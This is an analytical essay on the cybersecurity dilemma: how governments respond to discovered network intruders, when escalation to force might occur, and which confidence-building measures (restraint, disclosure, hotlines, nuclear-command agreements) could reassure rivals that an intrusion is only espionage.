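Officials who have found an intruder can't wait years to see whether an attack follows. They have to decide whether to watch the intruder, expel it, protest, retaliate or use force, possibly before their analysts agree on what the intruder wants. Each option also reveals information or gives up an advantage.

### What each response gives away

Watching the intruder keeps the discovery secret. Defenders can see what the intruder copies and which machines they try to reach, which is often the best evidence of purpose available. In Moonlight Maze, watching also gave the Americans time to set up their decoy website. Meanwhile, the intruder keeps collecting and can still do whatever damage the access allows. That may be tolerable on a network that holds research papers but is much harder to justify on one that controls pumps.

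Expulsion, if it works, removes that power. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* recounts that after American defenders repelled Russian hackers from Pentagon systems in 2015, the defence secretary, Ash Carter, said that no intruder's presence there could be a good thing, whatever the motive. But expelled intruders learn that the defenders have found them, and often how. A skilled group then tries to return by a route the defenders don't know about. If defenders find and close only one of an intruder's three ways in, the intruder knows to hide the other two.

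Expelling an intruder can also disrupt the network's owner. In November 2026, *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks* (Ma, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud computing platform, and reached the part that controls the rest. One application on the platform combines air defence radar data from across North America, so switching everything off would also have been dangerous. According to Reuters's sources, the response was to stop moving office applications onto the platform and to stop updating those already there. At that point it was unclear who the intruders were, how far they had got or whether they had taken any data.

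A government that protests an intrusion has to give details or the rival can easily deny it, but those details show the rival what the defenders can see. Protests can also end talks that might have helped. In 2014 the United States briefed Chinese officials on its military cyber strategy, and regular talks seemed possible. Then the US Justice Department indicted Chinese officers for industrial espionage, which Buchanan and Cunningham say derailed the effort.

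Retaliation can mean economic sanctions or breaking into the rival's networks. Breaking in risks exposing access that an agency spent years getting, and it gives the rival an intrusion of its own to worry about. Under President Obama's secret directive of 2012, the president had to approve any cyber operation likely to have significant consequences, even one meant only to collect intelligence. President Trump gave military commanders more freedom in 2018. *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House went further in August 2026 and authorised private cyber firms to strike foreign targets. Such strikes could make misreadings more likely, because the target government may not know how closely the firm was following official orders.

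Buchanan and Cunningham count any attack as force, whether it is a cyberattack or an airstrike. A government might use force to stop a rival's attack before it starts, to use a hacked weapon system while it still works, to warn the rival to stop, or to destroy the units that would carry out the attack. Force is also the hardest response to undo if the intruder turns out to be a spy or a teenage hacker.

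### Four paths from discovery to force or restraint

Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist then at George Washington University, asked what leaders would do if they found an intruder in an important network during a crisis. They define a crisis as a confrontation over vital interests, with little time to resolve it and a sharply higher risk of war. They describe four paths leaders could take.

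| Path | How leaders see the intrusion | What else influences them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inadvertent escalation** | A serious threat | Nothing else is needed | Force |
| **Deliberate escalation** | A serious but tolerable threat | Reasons to fight, such as showing resolve or gaining a military advantage | Force |
| **Bluster** | Not a serious threat | Nothing else is needed | Restraint |
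| **Countervailing pressure** | A serious threat | Reasons not to fight, such as low stakes or a probable defeat | Restraint |

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state worsens a conflict through an act it did not consider escalatory. Here, the intruding state thought it was only spying. The cybersecurity dilemma itself could cause a war in this way. In deliberate escalation, the intrusion is closer to an excuse, because the leaders of the state that discovered it would have tolerated it if they had no other reason to fight. Outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart, because a government that wanted to fight anyway could also say that the intrusion had left it no choice.

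Leaders on the bluster path might even find the intrusion reassuring, as a sign that the rival prefers hacking to war. On the countervailing path, uncertainty can help moderates in a government argue against attacking anyone over an intrusion that may be espionage. A state with several enemies also has to worry about attacking the wrong one.

Buchanan and Cunningham suggest four ways a discovered intrusion could lead to inadvertent escalation, one of which is fear of a military disadvantage. A weak state might lose the few weapons that could stave off defeat, and a strong state might lose the advanced systems it counts on for a decisive victory. Leaders would rather trace the intruder, work out the purpose and clean the network, but they may not have time. A strike wouldn't clean the network either, so it helps only if the government can use the threatened system before it fails or destroy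 whoever would carry out the attack.

Leaders may also read hostility into the intrusion. They are in a crisis because the rival has already done something alarming, so they tend to assume the worst about anything ambiguous. They might even take the intrusion as a sign that a conventional attack is about to begin.

The effects of emotion are less predictable. Buchanan and Cunningham draw on work by Rose McDermott, who expects frightened leaders to become pessimistic and cautious, and angry ones to become optimistic and take risks. Surprise makes people more likely to think an act was deliberate. An unexpected discovery could therefore push one president towards talks and another towards retaliation.

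The last mechanism is how knowledge is distributed within a government. The technicians who see such intrusions every month may not be present when senior generalists make the decision, and the generalists often rely on misleading analogies. Robert Work, a deputy defence secretary, once described fairly minor operations against the Islamic State as "dropping cyberbombs", for example.

Of the four mechanisms, only the fear of a military disadvantage would influence a calm and well-informed leader. The other three depend on mistakes or moods, so a government can reduce their effect by including technicians in the discussion and asking them how unusual the intrusion is.

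### The verdict on the United States and China

Chinese military authors accept most of the premises of this argument. The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* treats cyber surveillance and attack as technically alike. A 2017 book with the same title, from China's National Defense University, says the line between war and peace is less clear in cyberspace, where a long confrontation often "directly merges into actual war". Two other military authors thought it very difficult to say when such a war begins, because each side establishes its access early.

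Buchanan and Cunningham found almost no sign that these authors had gone on to conclude that a rival might mistake Chinese spying for preparation for an attack and respond with force. In 2016 an unnamed expert at the Academy of Military Science warned that cyber operations could lead to escalation if their effects were too weak or too strong, but did not mention that spying might be misread. The nearest exception is an article in *China Military Science* by Ariel Levite, of an American think tank, and Lyu Jinghua, a former Chinese colonel. They warned in passing that a rival might misinterpret intelligence operations as attacks or preparation for them.

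This silence could mean that Chinese strategists have considered the danger and think it small. Liu Yangyue, of China's National University of Defense Technology, argued that states under cyber attack do not inevitably assume the worst. The silence could also mean that few strategists have thought about the danger. Buchanan and Cunningham favour this second explanation, partly because Chinese writing on nuclear strategy and crisis management has also tended to overlook inadvertent escalation. They acknowledge that their evidence is thin, since military plans are secret and the public texts they used are mostly from 2013 to 2017.

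American officials know about the danger but are confident that they can manage it, while Chinese officials may not have considered how their own spying might look. Both countries might therefore enter a crisis believing that their own spying was safe.

Buchanan and Cunningham conclude that the risk of inadvertent escalation "cannot be dismissed", but their findings "by no means prove" that it is likely. They chose a crisis between the United States and China because they expected any danger of this kind to be easiest to see there, so the lack of clear support should count somewhat against the theory. They add that China would have had a strong reason for restraint in the 2010s, since it would probably have lost a war. That reason weakens as the Chinese armed forces catch up.

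### When force would pay

The invented intrusions at the water utility and the foreign ministry can show how a crisis changes the decision. Suppose an attack through either network would cause a loss of 100, and using force would certainly prevent it but cause a loss of 80. Force then reduces the expected loss only if the chance of an attack is above 0.80.

In peacetime neither intrusion reaches that threshold. The danger was 0.77 at the utility and 0.34 at the ministry, assuming a 0.30 chance that an intruder who was only spying would later use the access for an attack. If a crisis doubles that chance to 0.60, the danger rises to 0.87 at the utility and 0.62 at the ministry. Of the 12 intrusions in water utilities, 8 are preparation for attack and an expected 2.4 of the other 4 would now lead to one, which makes 10.4 in 12. Of the 34 in ministries, 2 are preparation and an expected 19.2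 of the other 32 would lead to an attack, which makes 21.2 in 34.

| | Water utility | Foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Danger in peacetime | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Danger in a crisis | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Does force pay in a crisis, at a threshold of 0.80? | Yes | No |
| Chance of a spy switching above which force pays | 0.40 | 0.79 |

The case for force has appeared only because relations between the two countries have worsened. The code, the victim and the stolen files are the same as before, and nobody at the utility has learned anything new about the intruder.

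So far the choice has been between force and doing nothing. Suppose the defenders could also expel the intruder, with a loss of 5 and a 90% chance of finishing before an attack. At the utility in a crisis, the expected loss is 87 from doing nothing and 80 from force. For expulsion it is 5 plus a tenth of 87, or about 14. Force would be the better choice only if expulsion had less than about a 13% chance of working in time. The argument for force therefore depends on expulsion being very unlikely to finish before an attack. That is possible in a crisis that lasts days, but defenders can do a good deal beforehand to make expulsion faster.

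Defenders can also reduce the loss. The Ukrainian electricity companies restored power in six hours because engineers could operate the substations by hand. If similar preparations at the utility cut the loss from 100 to below 80, force would not be worthwhile even against an intruder who was certain to attack.

The result is just as sensitive to how likely force is to prevent the attack. If that chance were only 90%, the threshold would rise to 0.89 and the utility would fall just short. Leaders who think war is coming anyway will count less of its cost against striking first. If they put the cost at 60 instead of 80, the threshold drops to 0.60 and even the ministry qualifies, although there is still a 94% chance that its intruder is only spying. This is the pressure to strike first that Jervis described.

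### Lindsay's case for calm and Buchanan's reply

Lindsay doubts that leaders would often get near such thresholds. In the roundtable by Nye and colleagues, Lindsay points out that states hit by disruptive attacks or large spying campaigns have held back, for example by doing nothing, imposing sanctions or responding covertly. They do so because both sides want to limit the conflict, and hacking lets them compete without fighting.

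An American decision in June 2019 fits this well. After Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump cancelled air strikes that might have killed about 150 people but allowed a cyber attack on Iranian computer systems. Iran did not respond violently. The case appears in Healey and Jervis (2020), *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*.

Lindsay's point that a failed attack can end useful spying is another reason to expect restraint. Spies who get caught can rebuild their methods and have not necessarily shown hostile intent, while a failed saboteur has revealed it. Lindsay also draws on part of Buchanan's own argument to reason that if defensive intrusions make attacks harder to prepare, a careful attacker will be less confident that its attack would work.

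Discovering an intrusion can even discourage war. A government that finds intruders throughout its military networks may make concessions because it concludes that its rival would win a war or cares more about the dispute. In the Cold War, the Soviet Union detected American efforts to track its nuclear forces and learned from them how vulnerable those forces were. The spying contest was expensive, but each side learned from it what the other would defend.

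This last argument fits a long campaign better than a single intrusion. A government that finds one intruder can try to remove it, which may also end the rival's advantage. The government has reason to make concessions only if it believes other intruders remain undetected, and that belief could frighten it as easily as deter it.

In reply, Buchanan called the evidence "mixed". He accepted that most hacking stays well below the level of war and that no state had launched a physical strike in response to a cyber attack. But victims often think about intrusions in military terms, even when nothing is damaged. His examples are Hamre's talk of a cyber war during Moonlight Maze and the fear of Iraq during Solar Sunrise. He worried most about an intrusion discovered during a crisis, when leaders might be less restrained, and noted that a new leader might see the same intrusion differently.

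In both of Buchanan's examples, officials were alarmed but did not attack. The examples support Buchanan on how leaders see intrusions and Lindsay on what leaders then do. Buchanan and Lindsay therefore disagree mostly about crises, where neither has much evidence. They agree that leaders who know about the cybersecurity dilemma are less likely to fall into it.

### The red-herring criticism

Beckerman, a scholar of international relations at Durham University, goes further than Lindsay. In *Is there a cyber security dilemma?* (2022), Beckerman argues that there isn't one and calls the idea a red herring that distracts researchers from more useful work.

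Beckerman argues that cyber capabilities don't start an arms race, partly because states have nothing definite to match. A government can count a rival's tanks and buy enough weapons to match them, but it can't count a rival's cyber capabilities. A past cyber attack is also little guide to the next one, because each exploits particular weaknesses that the victim can then fix. Beckerman regards American and Russian intrusions into each other's electric grids as "normal and almost good practice" between rivals that already aim nuclear missiles at each other's cities.

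The rest concerns psychology. Societies have settled ideas about who their enemies are, and an intrusion rarely adds a new enemy. Leaders also find it easier to build defences than to work out how to force a rival to change its behaviour. Beckerman's main example is Shamoon, the Iranian cyber attack on Saudi Aramco in 2012. Although the two countries were bitter rivals and Iranian hackers used Shamoon against Saudi targets several more times up to 2019, the Saudis responded by improving their cybersecurity.

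Beckerman makes a good case that hacking alone is unlikely to start a war between states, but Buchanan also fears escalation inside computer networks, such as a move from espionage to sabotage, which Beckerman deliberately leaves out. Beckerman also treats espionage and sabotage together as "cyber warfare", and so does not address the difficulty of telling them apart.

The point about measurement can also lead to the opposite conclusion. Buchanan's book, as Slayton summarises it, treats partial knowledge as the most dangerous kind because governments know enough about a rival's capabilities to worry, but not enough to judge how worried to be. Governments have certainly expanded their cyber forces. Healey and Jervis count 25 people in the US military's central cyber force in 1998, about 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018, and list many other countries that set up cyber commands. Some of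 this growth follows the spread of computers, but American officials repeatedly justified it by citing rivals' actions.

Beckerman allows one exception, for cyber attacks that threaten a foreign leader's hold on power. These might be more provocative than other attacks, and Beckerman thinks current models of escalation don't account for them.

### Nuclear command systems

In the calculation above, a spy who never switched to attack did no harm. Acton explains why this assumption fails for nuclear command systems (the sensors, computers and communication links that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to nuclear forces).

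A state might enter such a network for a purely defensive reason, to get warning if its rival prepares to launch. But the data it collects might also reveal where the rival keeps its mobile missiles. An intruder could follow the missiles continuously, whereas satellites with sharp enough cameras pass over any one place only occasionally. Even if the rival proves that the intruder is only spying, it still has to fear that the intruder will use the data to destroy those missiles in a first strike.

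Discovering an intrusion itself adds to the fear. A country that finds an intruder in its command network knows that at least some of its defences have failed, and Acton thinks it might conclude that an attack on its nuclear forces was imminent. Hiding missiles under camouflage creates no such moment of panic, because the country usually can't tell whether the camouflage has worked.

Its leaders might then feel they had to use their weapons before they lost them. Acton thinks that if they did, they would be more likely to use them in a limited way, to terrify the rival into backing down, than to try to disarm it. They might instead threaten nuclear use or move their missiles out of their bases, which would alarm the rival in turn.

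China and Russia have more reason for this fear than the United States, which is more confident that its forces would survive a first strike. But if Americans thought Russia was interfering with their early-warning system, they might wrongly suspect that it wanted to weaken American missile defences before a nuclear attack. When Acton wrote, American policy explicitly left open a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on these systems. Some of them also serve ordinary military operations, so code can more easily spread into them by accident.

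It is uncertain how much damage hackers could do. Acton thinks a cyber attack would at most delay a nuclear launch, because states have several command systems and could eventually find ways around a failure. Russian experts disagree about the danger. Three, including a former general in the missile forces, thought their country's command systems were too isolated to be vulnerable, while another thought cyber weapons were probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats. But a frightened government acts on what it believes, and because a good cyber attack might leave no trace, it could believe it was under attack even without having found an intruder.

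Governments that fear hacking might also remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, in case hackers used the locks against them, or let junior officers launch without orders from the capital. Either step would protect against a rival's interference but make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. A safer response is to keep less information that hackers could steal. Only the crew of an American missile submarine on patrol knows where it is, and Acton suggests that countries with mobile missiles on land consider whether they, too, could stop recording where the missiles go.

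### What the absence of armed retaliation shows

No state is known to have answered another state's hacking with a physical attack. Even Stuxnet, which broke centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, led only to more hacking, according to Beckerman. Governments are therefore very unlikely to go to war in peacetime over an intrusion that has damaged nothing.

There are exceptions, but none involves two states at peace. Beckerman lists two, an American drone campaign against the Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli air strike on Hamas hackers in 2019, both against armed groups. In June 2026 Walla reported a case that did involve a state, in a Hebrew article headlined *Commander of the Iranian hacker unit "Handala" killed in a strike during the war with Iran*. This case shows that hackers can become targets during a war, but it provides little evidence about whether hacking could start one.

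There is less evidence about crises. In *What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?*, Fischerkeller (2022) pointed out that nobody had experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed equals, and warned against assuming that the restraint of calmer times would continue. In war games, American officials mostly held back cyber attacks until conventional fighting had begun, and in surveys, the American public was less willing to retaliate for cyber attacks than for physical ones. Neither finding shows how leaders would react to an intruder they had just discovered.

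Healey and Jervis think the calm may have had more to do with the period than with the nature of hacking. Cyber conflict developed after the Cold War, when the major powers were avoiding every kind of armed attack on one another. They argue that in a severe crisis the same tools could instead lead to escalation, partly because states would feel pressure to use their access before losing it, as Slayton also described.

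The past cases also mostly concern retaliation for harm already done. A strike could not have repaired Iran's centrifuges, for example. Leaders who find an intruder in a military network on the eve of a war would be trying to prevent harm, which would give them a reason to strike that the victims of past attacks did not have. Their choice would probably depend less on precedent than on whether their technicians could remove the intruder in time.

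## Convincing a rival that an intrusion is only espionage

When a government finds an intruder, the state responsible may say it was only spying. If so, both sides would be safer with the target believing it. But a state preparing an attack would say the same thing, so the target learns little from it.

The target can learn more from a costly signal, which is an act that shows a state's intent because a state with the opposite intent would lose too much by copying it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that any intruding state gains 30 if the target believes it is only spying, because the target then decides not to retaliate. The state can try to earn that belief by giving up its means of attack, such as the tools and access it would need to shut down the target's power grid. A state that only wants to spy loses 10 by doing this, since some of those tools also helped it spy. A would-be attacker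 loses 40 because it also loses the ability to attack, so only the spying state gains overall.

| | Mere spy | Would-be attacker | Attacker who can rebuild for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from being believed | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Cost of giving up the means of attack | 10 | 40 | 15 |
| Net result | +20 | −10 | +15 |
| Worth doing? | Yes | No | Yes |

In the first two columns, only the spy gives up the means of attack, so the target can safely believe any state that does. In the last column, the signal fails because the attacker can rebuild what it gave up at a loss of 5. It then loses only 15 by copying the spy, the spy's 10 plus 5 for rebuilding. Both kinds of state would give up the means of attack, and the target would have no reason to believe either. With these numbers, the signal works only if the attacker would lose more than 20 by rebuilding.

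The signal also fails if the target can't see it. If the target has only a one in four chance of confirming what the state gave up, the expected gain falls from 30 to 7.5. That is less than the 10 the spy loses by giving up the tools, so even an honest spy would keep them.

Secrecy makes assurances about intrusions hard to confirm. The White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, a secret 2012 directive known as PPD-20, includes "the intent to remain undetected" in its definition of spying on networks. A state can't show a rival that its tools are harmless without revealing where they are, and the rival would then remove them. So it can discuss a particular intrusion only after the rival has discovered it, when the rival is least likely to listen.

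Because an intrusion can be repurposed, a state may truthfully promise that it is only reading files, then decide a year later to delete them. Under PPD-20, collection includes gathering "information that can be used for future operations", so an American official could honestly describe an intrusion as collection even if it gathered information needed for a later attack.

To judge a measure meant to reassure a rival, it therefore helps to ask whether the rival can see it, whether it is hard to fake (meaning it would burden an attacker more than a spy), and whether the intruding state can undo it later.

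### Restraint by the intruding state

A state could stay out of networks where an intrusion would look most like preparation for attack, most obviously the control systems of power and water companies. Brown points out that states don't store secrets there, and that what an intruder could learn is probably useful only for planning an attack. Staying out could therefore serve as a costly signal, because a state planning an attack would give up much more than one that only wanted to spy. But spies sometimes have a reason to enter a badly protected control system, because it can be a way into a more interesting network. Hackers got the personal data of 70 million customers of the American retailer Target with the help of passwords stolen from its air-conditioning contractor.

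This measure is weak because restraint is hard to verify. If the target's technicians search and find no intruder, the rival may have stayed out or may have hidden well. The better a state is at detecting intruders, the more confident it can be that a rival has stayed out when a search finds nothing.

A dispute in 2025 shows how hard restraint is to confirm. Fortune (2025) relayed a Washington Post account of a pause in American cyber operations against Russia. The pause could have covered disabling malicious code on Russian networks. Charlie Moore, a retired general, said such pauses were fairly common during negotiations. But UNITED24 Media's *Pentagon Rejects Report Claiming U.S. Stopped Cyberattacks on Russia* reports that the Pentagon denied the defence secretary had cancelled or delayed anything. If American journalists couldn't establish whether the pause had happened, Russian officials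 would have struggled to do so by counting the intrusions they found. One source said planning for possible operations was continuing, so the United States could have ended any pause quickly.

Another option is to use tools that can't do damage. In 2008 malicious code on a flash drive infected a laptop at an American base in the Middle East, then spread through classified and unclassified military networks. The code looked for information and sent it out. Brown notes that nobody reported any ability to do damage and concludes that there was "little chance of mistaking the intent of the spying state". That seems too confident, because in Brown's own account of the attack on Sony, the hackers deleted data with the same capabilities they had used to steal it. The intruder may also be able to send a more harmful tool through the same opening. Leaving out destructive functions therefore proves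 little about intent, but it is still sensible because finding one would alarm the target.

A state could also keep its spies and its attackers in separate organisations. Outsiders can see some of this in laws, budgets and appointments, and the separation probably hinders attackers more than spies, since attackers want to use what the spies have learned. China once had something like this arrangement. Outside analysts believed that one department of its military's general staff handled cyber espionage and another handled attack, until reforms in 2015 and 2016 put both in a single force. In the United States, one general led both the NSA and Cyber Command. Both countries evidently valued close cooperation more than the reassurance that separation might have given.

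Even a real separation between spies and attackers would help only if the target could tell which organisation had broken in. The spies could also hand their access to the attackers in a crisis without outsiders noticing.

### High-level approval

Governments can also require senior officials to approve risky intrusions. PPD-20 required the president's approval for those likely to have "significant consequences", which covered loss of life, serious damage to property, the economy or foreign policy, and "significant responsive actions against the United States". To apply this last test properly, an official would have to consider how the target might react if it found the intruder.

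However, the head of the agency that wanted to carry out the operation decided whether it met the test. Acton thinks the people who plan such operations are generally not trained to judge how threatening an adversary would find an operation, and wants specialists in foreign leaders to take part. Acton also wants the president to decide on any operation that would directly affect another country's nuclear forces, and to be given at least one alternative that leaves those forces alone.

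A careful approval process can stop a dangerous intrusion, but it does little to reassure the target of an intrusion that goes ahead. The target can't see whether a president approved espionage or preparation for attack.

The history of PPD-20 also gave rivals good reason to distrust later public statements of US cyber policy. In a public fact sheet, the White House promised restraint, gave priority to network defence and law enforcement, and did not mention offensive operations. The full text, which Snowden leaked the following year, ordered agencies to prepare for such operations.

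The rules in PPD-20 did not last long either. President Trump rescinded the directive in 2018, as an official confirmed in CyberScoop's *PPD-20 elimination opens arguments over how U.S. should conduct offensive hacking operations*. Its replacement, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, remains classified, but the law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026) describes it as delegating authority to the defence secretary so that Cyber Command could act more quickly. Fryer-Biggs's *The Pentagon Has Prepared a Cyberattack Against Russia* reports that in autumn 2018 military hackers received permission to enter Russian systems to prepare to retaliate if Russia interfered in the midterm elections.

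Under President Biden, officials tried to restore some oversight. The National Interest's *More Oversight Won't Slow Down America's Fight Against Ransomware* lists their aims, including giving the White House and State Department more control and avoiding friction with countries whose networks an operation passes through. CyberScoop reported an agreement that gave the State Department more say in whether and how to notify such countries. These notifications were for third countries, so they would not have reassured the target.

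Outsiders can't tell how much of Biden's revision survives. The American cyber strategy of March 2026 gives priority to offensive operations, according to BISI's *Trump's Cyber Strategy*. The White House published the rules of the August 2026 programme for private firms in *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). The programme covers foreign criminal groups but excludes those that belong to a foreign government or operate wholly under its direction. Two senior officials, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, oversee the operations, and each operation needs written approval. They cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to count as a use of force.

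Two details of the programme could still worry a foreign government. First, its definition of surveillance includes collecting information for later disruptive operations, much as PPD-20's did. Second, officials will assume a group is independent of any government unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. An American firm could therefore enter the computers of hackers who also work for a state. That state would find an intruder controlled by the US government, and might not believe the firm was looking for criminals.

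### Buchanan's remedies

Buchanan's book proposes three remedies, which Slayton summarises in the roundtable by Nye and colleagues. States should strengthen their baseline defences, the most capable states should build trust in each other, and states should send costly signals that make everyone safer, such as supporting stronger encryption and disclosing zero-days.

Baseline defences are the ordinary measures that every network needs, such as installing software updates. They don't depend on anyone's promises, and the owner can check that they are in place. Slayton wondered why Buchanan recommended them if attackers have the advantage, but also noted the book's finding that most successful intrusions use known flaws the owners could have fixed. This finding makes the recommendation more persuasive. Like the window bars in Jervis's example of the householder, better defences keep out some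 intruders, whatever their purpose, without frightening anyone.

A state that discloses a zero-day gives up a way into every system that has the flaw. The rival can see the disclosure, and the state can't take it back once people have installed the fix, so on these two points disclosure does better than any of the measures above. But it is a poor way to tell a spy from an attacker, because spies need unknown flaws too. In the example, a spy lost 10 by giving up the means of attack, and an attacker lost 40. If they disclosed a flaw, each might lose 30, which would show that the state was willing to make a sacrifice but not whether it was spying or planning an attack. The rival also can't see how many other flaws the state has kept.

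Supporting strong encryption is even less suited to reassuring a rival. Encryption protects the contents of messages, so it hinders an intruder who wants to read them more than one who wants to switch off a pump. A government that supports it shows that it will accept some loss of intelligence. That support may make the internet safer, but it gives the rival little evidence that an intruder in a fuel depot's computers is only spying.

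The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, doubts that diplomatic trust would work. It calls trust a "fuzzy concept" and points out that states often break agreements when conditions change. It describes the cybersecurity dilemma as a game in which two states each choose to defend or attack. Each gets a payoff of 2 if both defend and 1 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 3 and its victim gets 0. Each state gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

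The group proposes changing the payoffs. An independent organisation, with no government role in its decisions, would publish authoritative findings about who was behind an intrusion. This would lower the payoff from attacking, while better network monitoring would raise the payoff from defending. If each state then gained 1 more from defending and 1 less from attacking, both would defend.

In this game, each state would like to attack a peaceful neighbour, so it does not describe a security dilemma. Suppose instead that a lone attacker gets a payoff of only 1, because it never wanted to attack and only feared being attacked. A state then does better to defend if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to defend, so reassurance can change its choice. The proposed organisation could help reassure states by ruling out mistakes about who the intruder was, like the one in Solar Sunrise, but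 the target would still have to work out why the intruder broke in.

### What the law and the UN norms cover

International law forbids the use of force but not espionage, and capabilities that an intruder plants in a network for later use are hard to classify. Brown puts them in a separate category between espionage and attack, and does not count merely planting them as cyber aggression.

How a state spies can also matter. Brown says that invading a military base across a border and causing hundreds of casualties to seize one hard drive would be a military attack, even though its only purpose is to get information. The answer is less clear if a small team slips in and inserts a flash drive. Scale may matter too. If spies secretly alter hundreds of thousands of computer components and the owners have to throw them away, that could be more than simple spying. Brown leaves open when a state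 may strike first at an intruder who seems to be spying but could turn destructive.

International law does little to help a state prove that it is only spying, because both espionage and preparation for an attack can go on for years without amounting to a use of force.

The UN's norms on cyberspace have a similar gap. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure or impair its services to the public. The norm is voluntary, and a state that enters a power company's network without disrupting anything can claim to have respected it. A rule against entering such networks would reassure the target much more, because it wouldn't have to judge the intruder's purpose.

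### The Obama–Xi accord

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither country would steal intellectual property through hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The agreement did not cover other spying. Brown explains the reasoning for such a distinction, which is that spying on governments may make the world a little safer by reducing surprise, whereas stealing trade secrets only moves wealth around and weakens the incentive to innovate.

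The best official evidence on compliance comes from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which said in *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) that Chinese hacking continued, but "at lower volumes" than before the accord. Most detected operations against private industry focused on defence contractors with security clearances, or on technology and communications firms whose products support networks worldwide. Acton concludes that China largely stopped hacking for commercial gain, even if it did not comply perfectly.

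The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. The agency could count only the intrusions that someone had detected. The Chinese military was also reorganising its hackers at around the same time, and this too may have reduced their activity. Some of the intrusions that continued look commercial. The agency described a campaign in 2017 against engineering, telecommunications and aerospace companies. American prosecutors also charged three Chinese citizens with hacking companies in finance, engineering and technology from 2011 until May 2017, well after the accord.

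Even with full information, compliance with the accord would be hard to judge because it depends on what the thief intends to do with the secrets. Brown cites the F-35 fighter, whose plans hackers took from American contractors in 2007. The data apparently went to a Chinese manufacturer, which presumably profited from it while also strengthening China's air force. China has argued that its economy is part of its national security, and on that view almost any theft could qualify as permitted spying.

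The accord is a hopeful precedent because two rivals agreed on a limit and at least one may have changed its behaviour. But it offered no reassurance about sabotage. Volt Typhoon's hackers had entered American infrastructure by early 2019 at the latest, and the accord did not forbid them to prepare an attack there.

### Keeping out of nuclear command systems

Acton proposes that states agree not to conduct any cyber operations against each other's nuclear forces or command systems, where even espionage could make a rival fear a first strike. Any intrusion would break the agreement, so a state that found one would not have to determine whether it was meant for espionage or sabotage to know that its rival had broken the agreement.

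No inspector could confirm that a state was keeping the promise. Acton argues that fear of discovery could still enforce it, because each country would presumably be scanning its own networks constantly and could respond in kind. Suppose a state values the intelligence from an intrusion at 20 and the harm from being discovered at 50. It would then gain by breaking the promise only if the chance of discovery were below 40%. In a crisis, the same intelligence might be worth 45, and the state would gain unless the chance of discovery were above 90%. The promise would be weakest when a misunderstanding was most dangerous, so detection would have to be very good.

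The two sides would also have to agree on which systems it covered. Some American early-warning and communication systems serve both nuclear and ordinary forces, and a rival would be reluctant to give up spying on the ordinary ones. As a smaller first step, Acton suggests that states assure each other that only a head of state or government can approve an operation against these systems. Such assurances are hard to verify, but they might at least prevent a junior commander from starting a nuclear crisis. Some Chinese scholars have endorsed proposals for both countries to stay out of these systems altogether.

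Rivals have agreed on rules about spying before. In the arms control agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other watch their missiles from space. They promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", which mostly meant satellites, and not to deliberately hide weapons from them.

The United States and the Soviet Union could agree not to interfere with each other's spy satellites because a satellite that photographs a missile silo can't damage it. A similar agreement for computer networks would mean tolerating intruders who might be able to shut the networks down. The precedent suggests that rivals will accept spying when its tools are visibly different from weapons, and few intrusions meet that condition. Agreed inspections, which some people have also proposed for AI projects, can meet it more easily because the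 inspected country decides what the visitors may bring and where they may go.

### Hotlines

In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on three channels for discussing cyber incidents. One links the White House to the Kremlin, another uses the two countries' nuclear risk reduction centres, and a third connects their technical response teams. As of 2020 the United States and China had a general defence hotline and a line for cybercrime, but no channel dedicated to military intrusions, so generalists would probably have handled the discussions in a crisis.

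A guilty state can deny involvement over a hotline as easily as an innocent one, so a denial is weak evidence. If American officials had called Baghdad during Solar Sunrise, Iraq would have truthfully denied involvement, and the Americans would have had little reason to believe it.

A hotline is more useful for passing on facts that the other side can check. A state accused of someone else's intrusion could share what it knows about the real culprit. A state that was responsible could say where its tools are and how to remove them. It would give up the espionage as well as any chance to attack, but the target's technicians could confirm the information within hours. They still couldn't be sure that the state had disclosed every tool.

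Another benefit of a hotline, according to Acton, is that it could lead to more ambitious measures. The hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis was modest, but it began a long process that eventually led the United States and the Soviet Union to inspect each other's nuclear forces. That process also required political change in the Soviet Union, so a hotline today would not guarantee the same result.

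### Ranking the measures

The table ranks the measures by how much each would reduce a target's fear that an intruder is preparing an attack. Baseline defences come first because they work even if the target believes nothing its rival says. The nuclear promise ranks above general restraint because it sets a limit that both sides have agreed on, although it covers few networks. Disclosing flaws is the hardest measure to undo, but it ranks lower because spies would have to give up so much. The order of the middle rows is debatable.

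| Rank | Measure | Can the target see it? | Is it costly to fake? | Can the state undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stronger baseline defences | Yes, the target builds them | Does not apply | The rival cannot |
| 2 | Promise to keep out of nuclear command systems | Only breaches that it detects | Yes | Yes, at the risk of discovery |
| 3 | Staying out of power and water control systems | Partly, by searching for intruders | Yes | Yes, but an attack takes time to prepare |
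| 4 | Disclosing software flaws | Yes | No, it may cost a spy just as much | No |
| 5 | Hotlines | Yes | Only if the state reveals its tools | Words yes, revealed tools no |
| 6 | Separate spying and attack organisations | Partly | Somewhat | Yes |
| 7 | High-level approval | Rarely | No | Yes |
| 8 | Tools without destructive functions | Only after finding them | No | Yes |
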